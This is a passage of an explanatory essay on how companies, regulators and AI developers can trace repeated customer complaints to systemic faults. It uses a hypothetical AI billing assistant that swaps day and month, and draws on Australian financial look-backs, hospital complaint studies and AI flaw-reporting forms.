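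Heavy fines can also lead companies to report anything doubtful. Most breaches of the AI Act carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land. American vehicle regulators already struggled to screen the complaints they received. A narrow reporting trigger keeps the number of reports manageable but leaves out small harms to many people. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds that suit a policy's purpose and revising them over time. A threshold based on the number of people affected would suit the insurance fee better than one based on the harm to each person, but the company would first have to count the people affected.

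Compulsory reporting can also discourage a company from looking for faults. Under Article 73, the deadline depends on when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident. A company that never compares its complaints may never realise it has something to report, and its lawyers may advise staff to avoid words that suggest a serious fault, as General Motors avoided "stall". Article 72 should reduce this problem once it takes effect, because a provider that fails to analyse its data will break the law even if it never learns of an incident. SB 53 has no equivalent for everyday failures, so a developer can leave its users' complaints unsorted without breaching it.

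## What would bring a repeated complaint to someone who can fix the cause?

A company that wants to find systemic flaws needs a way for the employee who grants a refund to report the problem to someone who can change the system. Hospitals have often lacked one. Van Dael, Reader and colleagues (2020) reviewed 84 sources on patient complaints and interviewed 13 people who dealt with them at a large London hospital for their paper *Learning from complaints in healthcare*. Staff there put answering each patient ahead of classifying the complaint, and they relied on memory and word of mouth to spot systemic problems.

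The reviewers recommend a separate process for finding causes, alongside the usual handling of each case. Patients would probably approve, because in all four of the reviewed studies that compared the two motives, complainants put more weight on protecting others than on getting better care for themselves. But a customer with a wrong charge may care more about the money.

### One fault, from refund to repair

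The travel company could have traced its insurance fee without outside help. Suppose instead that a British electricity company lets customers choose a payment date through an AI billing assistant, which runs on a model rented from an AI developer. On 1 May the developer releases a new version, which sometimes writes dates with the month first. The company's billing system reads dates with the day first. When a customer asks to pay on 6 May, the assistant writes 05/06 and the billing system schedules the payment for 5 June. The customer misses the 20 May deadline and has to pay a £12 late fee.

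The billing system rejects dates that have passed or don't exist, and the assistant then tries again with the day and month in the right order. In May, only customers who choose the 6th to the 12th can end up with a wrong date, so an engineer who tests the assistant with 20 May will see it work correctly.

During the month, 800 customers get a wrong date. Staff happen to notice 15 of these errors in time to correct them, and the other 785 customers are charged the fee. Of those, 24 complain to the support desk, which refunds them, and nine go to the disputes team, which cancels the fee. A refund-only process would stop here, with every complaint closed. The company would have returned £396 to 33 people and kept £9,024 from the other 752.

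In a fuller process, the support agent still refunds the £12 at once. ECRI's *Reporting and Second-Order Problem Solving* similarly advises hospital staff to deal with the immediate problem and then report it. It cites 2015 research in which staff mostly dealt with problems without reporting them, a habit the researchers called "fixing and forgetting".

The refund tool has one field for the remedy and another for the suspected cause. Software adds the model version, the date the customer asked for and the date the billing system received. An agent who sees a payment date of 5 June will probably guess that the customer chose the wrong day. With both dates on file, an engineer can correct that guess even after the agent has closed the ticket.

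The agent also links the case to a problem record, which stays open until someone repairs the cause or decides not to. Refunds, cancelled fees and corrected dates all count towards the same record, although three teams handle them in separate programs. Suppose the company reviews any problem with 20 linked cases in a month. By 24 May, staff have corrected 15 dates, the support desk has given six refunds and the disputes team has cancelled three fees. The record then has 24 linked cases, enough for a review, although no single team has handled 20.

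Other triggers can catch problems that don't reach 20 cases. One case is enough to prompt a review if the harm is serious, such as a threat to cut off service to someone who uses medical equipment at home. A high reversal rate can also prompt one. If the disputes team usually cancels three in ten of the late fees that customers challenge, but nine in ten after a date change, someone should find out why. The right thresholds depend on how many such cases the company normally gets.

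Each problem record names an owner, in this case the manager of the billing assistant, who can pause a feature or return to an earlier version without waiting for a committee. It also names a deputy, because a problem can be forgotten when its owner leaves, as happened when a screener left the American car safety regulator in 2008. The manager turns off date changes in the assistant and sends customers to a web form instead. The form is a nuisance, but using it prevents more wrong dates while engineers compare the linked cases and find that the day and month were swapped.

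An engineer first adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to write the day first. This fixes every reported date. The company then tests requests that nobody has complained about, including "a week on Friday" and a change to a meter-reading appointment. The appointments are still wrong because they use a different tool. The engineers then make every tool require the month as a word, so dates are unambiguous whichever order the model uses.

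The company can now search for every conversation since 1 May in which the date the customer asked for differs from the date on the account. It finds the 752 people who are still out of pocket, refunds them without making them apply, and corrects any late-payment reports it sent to credit agencies. It then publishes the cause, the model version, the dates and the number of people affected, so that other businesses using the model can check their own systems.

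### Look-backs in Australian finance

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which handles disputes between customers and financial firms, already does much of this from outside the firms. Its *Systemic issues* describes how AFCA investigates when a complaint may point to a wider problem. If AFCA decides the problem is systemic, it works with the firm to find everyone affected, compensate them for any loss and prevent a repeat. It must also report the problem to a regulator or other relevant body within 15 days.

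AFCA receives more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to Insurance Business' *AFCA complaints highlight ongoing access barriers for First Nations consumers*. In the first half of 2025 it carried out 86 detailed investigations into systemic issues, roughly one for every 600 complaints. AFCA's *Systemic Issues Insights Report* (2026) estimates that the issues affected 342,194 people and small businesses. Firms paid A$3.4 million in refunds and other compensation, or about A$10 per person on average, though some customers needed a corrected credit file more than money. The amounts vary widely, and an earlier half-year edition lists refunds of A$40.4 million and remedies for 139,011 people.

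One of the 2025 investigations concerned a lender that had wrongly sent customers letters refusing them help with financial hardship. Some went out automatically, without a person checking them, because of wrongly coded entries. The lender traced 228 incorrect refusals between 2022 and 2024, contacted the customers and reconsidered their requests where appropriate.

A look-back can also show that a problem affected more customers than the company first estimated. In one of AFCA's *Case studies*, a lender's software treated a change to a struggling customer's loan as a refinancing, which cancelled the customer's insurance. The lender first thought the problem might have affected about 10,000 customers, but later identified about 14,300. It expected to refund more than A$669,000, or about A$47 each, which many people might not have pursued on their own.

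How a company contacts people also matters. Another firm had failed to act on 2,315 error logs from credit agencies, so some customers' files still showed debts on closed accounts. It invited affected customers to ask for an assessment of their losses. By February 2025, 92 had done so, and the firm had offered 58 of them more than A$70,000 in total. Some of those who didn't reply may have lost nothing, but others may have missed the letter or distrusted it. The electricity company avoids this problem by refunding everyone automatically.

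AFCA's figures don't show how many of these problems the firms would have found without it. But AFCA still sees firms treating complaints as isolated events, even though Australian rules have required them to look for systemic issues since October 2021. King & Wood Mallesons' *New complaints reporting requirements* explains that firms must encourage staff to escalate possible issues, analyse complaint data regularly and report the results of investigations internally. These rules evidently don't guarantee that a busy complaints team will do those things well.

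### What complaints reveal about hospitals

The case for this extra work depends partly on whether complaints contain information a company lacks. The best evidence comes from hospitals. Gillespie and Reader (2018) analysed 1,110 healthcare complaints from across England, using a tool they had developed to classify the problems in each. They found an average of 1.87 problems per complaint, and 23% of the problems involved major or catastrophic harm.

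The complaints were especially informative about three things that hospitals find hard to monitor: problems when patients enter or leave care, failures made up of many small problems in different places, and things staff failed to do, such as listening to a worried patient. LSE's *Patient complaints reveal quality and safety 'blind spots' in healthcare delivery* (2018) gives cancelled appointments as an example. Ward staff can't see what happens to a patient who never arrives. *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* found similar blind spots.

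In *Stakeholders in safety*, Reader and Gillespie (2020) tested whether complaints were also related to deaths. They asked 137 British hospital trusts for 50 complaints each and received 2,017 usable ones from 59 trusts. Two psychology graduates rated the severity of each clinical problem from 1 to 3 and scored other problems, such as car parking, as zero. The researchers compared each trust's average score with its ratio of actual deaths to the number expected for its patients.

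Trusts with more severe complaints tended to have more deaths than expected, with a correlation of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect match). Deaths had almost no relationship with the number of complaints per admission or the emotional tone of their wording. A model that used staff surveys and 242,859 incident reports filed by staff explained about 3% of the variation in death ratios. Adding patient surveys and complaints raised this to about 18%.

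A company that counts complaints, or uses software to score how angry they sound, would be relying on the two measures that failed in this study. Software can do better if it looks for safety incidents. Patient Safety Learning's *Online patient feedback as a safety valve* (2022) describes a later study in which Gillespie and Reader used software to search online feedback for them. The results were associated with hospital death rates and independent of what staff had reported.

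Fewer than half of the trusts in the 2020 study supplied complaints, and the results don't show that the events described in the complaints caused the deaths. Researchers also disagree about how well the death ratio measures safety. Van Dael and colleagues found that ethnic minorities and people with less money or education complain less often, so a process that starts only with complaints may reach their problems last.

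Many healthcare complaints are not upheld after investigation. *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway* argues that whether a complaint is upheld doesn't matter for improving care, because the patient still saw a reason to complain. That is reasonable when a hospital is deciding where to look for problems, but a company should check its records before it tells thousands of customers that it overcharged them.

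A few sources can also account for a large share of complaints. In *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (2013), Bismark, Spittal and colleagues studied 18,907 patient complaints to Australian health commissions about 11,148 doctors. They found that 3% of all doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints. Some concentration would occur by chance, because most doctors receive no complaints. But a rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that if complaints had fallen at random, about 13% of doctors would have accounted for the same share.

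Past complaints also helped predict future ones. A doctor with three complaints had a 38% chance of another within a year, and a doctor with five had a 59% chance. By then, many patients may already have had poor care, so Bismark and colleagues recommend acting earlier.

The commissions generally didn't rule on whether complaints were justified, and the researchers counted doctors without adjusting for how many patients each saw. A doctor with many complaints might be careless, very busy or working in a badly run clinic. Van Dael and colleagues prefer to use complaints to look for structural causes, partly because staff who fear blame are less open to learning from complaints. The electricity company could count complaints by model version, tool and type of request, which would show the cluster around date changes without ranking its employees.

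### When the pattern is spread across many companies

The electricity company had enough cases to find its fault, but a smaller business might have had only three. Suppose 200 businesses outside the United States use the same model to set dates, and each gets three complaints a month. None would reach a threshold of 20, although together they receive 600. Customers complain to the business they pay, so the model's developer may hear about none of these complaints, even though it could have compared them across all 200 businesses.

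The developer probably couldn't find the fault from its own records either. It may have a record that the model wrote 05/06, but that could mean May 6 or June 5. Only the business knows how its billing system read the date and whether the customer had to pay a fee. The developer knows when the model changed and how many requests each version handled.

For the developer to combine these facts, each business would have to report which version it used, what task failed, and the number of attempts and failures. The business would also need to describe its instructions and tools, and supply an example that reproduces the fault with invented customer details. The developer would have to announce every version change, share its list of open problems, and let businesses return to an older version. It could then see that all the complaints came from businesses that write the day before the month,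 and none from American ones, which would almost identify the cause.

A business might not want to share this much in case its failure rate reaches competitors, and a developer might not want customers to see every suspected flaw. This information gap can persist even when a business has a duty to supervise its suppliers. Jacobson reports in *AFCA releases latest systemic issues insights* that AFCA's next review warned of financial firms that couldn't clearly see how well their outsourced processes were performing, and of firms that treated automated output as final without enough human oversight.

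A neutral organisation could collect complaint counts from businesses and tell the developer about a pattern without naming the businesses. Computer security already has coordinators, such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, that pass reports of a weakness to the companies affected. These coordinators have begun to handle reports about AI too, but Longpre and colleagues found that the AI field has not yet made full use of them.

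People outside these companies can also report a flaw. A programmer who gets a wrong payment date from the electricity company and a wrong delivery date from a shop might realise that both use the same model. But the programmer may not know where to report this. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know about existing channels. The 12 reporting systems in their survey asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three allowed anonymous reports. There was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

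The proposed form, FLARE-AI, would let the programmer write one report and choose which developers, security coordinators and incident databases receive it. It has six required fields and asks further questions only when relevant. It steers people away from submitting child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. By default, the system doesn't keep copies of reports, because a central store of reports on unfixed flaws could help attackers.

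Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to clearer questions. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Even a very good report from one programmer would show only that the date fault exists, and the developer would still need figures from the businesses to learn how many people it affects.

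### Which steps have evidence behind them?

Very different kinds of evidence support the steps in the billing example. None of the studies here compared a company that follows the whole process with one that only gives refunds.

| Step | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Help the person, then report the fault | Tucker's experiments, in which good access to the person responsible for a process made difficult workarounds safer |
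| Record the cause and version separately from the remedy | Individual cases, such as Anthropic's slow search for its 2025 bugs |
| Link cases to a lasting record | Common practice in software, where duplicate reports added useful details |
| Count refunds, reversals and overrides together | A proposal, supported mainly by arithmetic |
| Review severe cases | Reader and Gillespie's link between severity and deaths |
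| Review repeated cases | Bismark and colleagues' finding that past complaints predict more |
| Review high reversal rates | A proposal, though Robodebt shows the danger of ignoring reversals |
| Give an owner power to pause the system | Individual cases, such as the delays at General Motors |
| Test the fix on new cases | Anthropic's experiments with training on cases that resemble a test |
| Run a look-back | Established practice in vehicle recalls and Australian finance |
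| Publish the result | Mostly a proposal, though van Dael and colleagues think visible improvements encourage more people to complain |

### Objections to the process

More triggers will produce more false alarms. The company can limit the disruption by keeping the first response short, such as an hour spent reading the linked cases, and pausing the system only if the harm is serious or a shared cause looks likely. Even experienced investigators open some cases and find no systemic issue. In one half-year, AFCA carried out 86 investigations and reported 50 systemic issues to regulators, though some of the remaining investigations may have been unfinished.

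A look-back also needs information about people who never complained, which conflicts with deleting their conversations quickly to protect their privacy. The electricity company could delete each conversation after a month but keep the two dates and the model version for longer. That would work for this fault but not for one that depends on a detail the company hadn't thought to keep, so any limit on storage will make some flaws impossible to trace.

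Cost is a harder objection. If the investigation takes 60 hours at £40 an hour, the company spends £2,400 on it, returns £9,024 that nobody had asked for, and loses the income from similar fees in later months. Refunding only those who complained would have cost £396. The company may avoid a fine or keep customers who would have left, but neither is certain. Companies that profit from a flaw may therefore need pressure from a body like AFCA.

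The fear of lawsuits that discourages companies from sharing incidents also discourages them from keeping internal records. The problem record would show that the company knew about the fault on 24 May, but also that it stopped the fault and repaid everyone, which should help its defence. Staff can also reduce the risk by recording dates and versions as facts and labelling any explanation as a guess. None of this will protect a company that documents a flaw and then ignores it. AFCA compromises by naming firms to regulators but keeping its investigations confidential, even from the person whose complaint started one.

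Targets can undermine the process too. If managers earn a bonus for having few open problems, staff have a reason to file the date fault under "customer error". Reader and Gillespie suggest that a hospital may have few formal complaints because it discourages them or reclassifies them as informal, which could help explain why the complaint count was unrelated to deaths. The electricity company could instead measure how quickly it acts on each problem and how many faults it finds before a customer complains. It could also have someone outside the billing team check a random sample of refunds for unrecorded causes.
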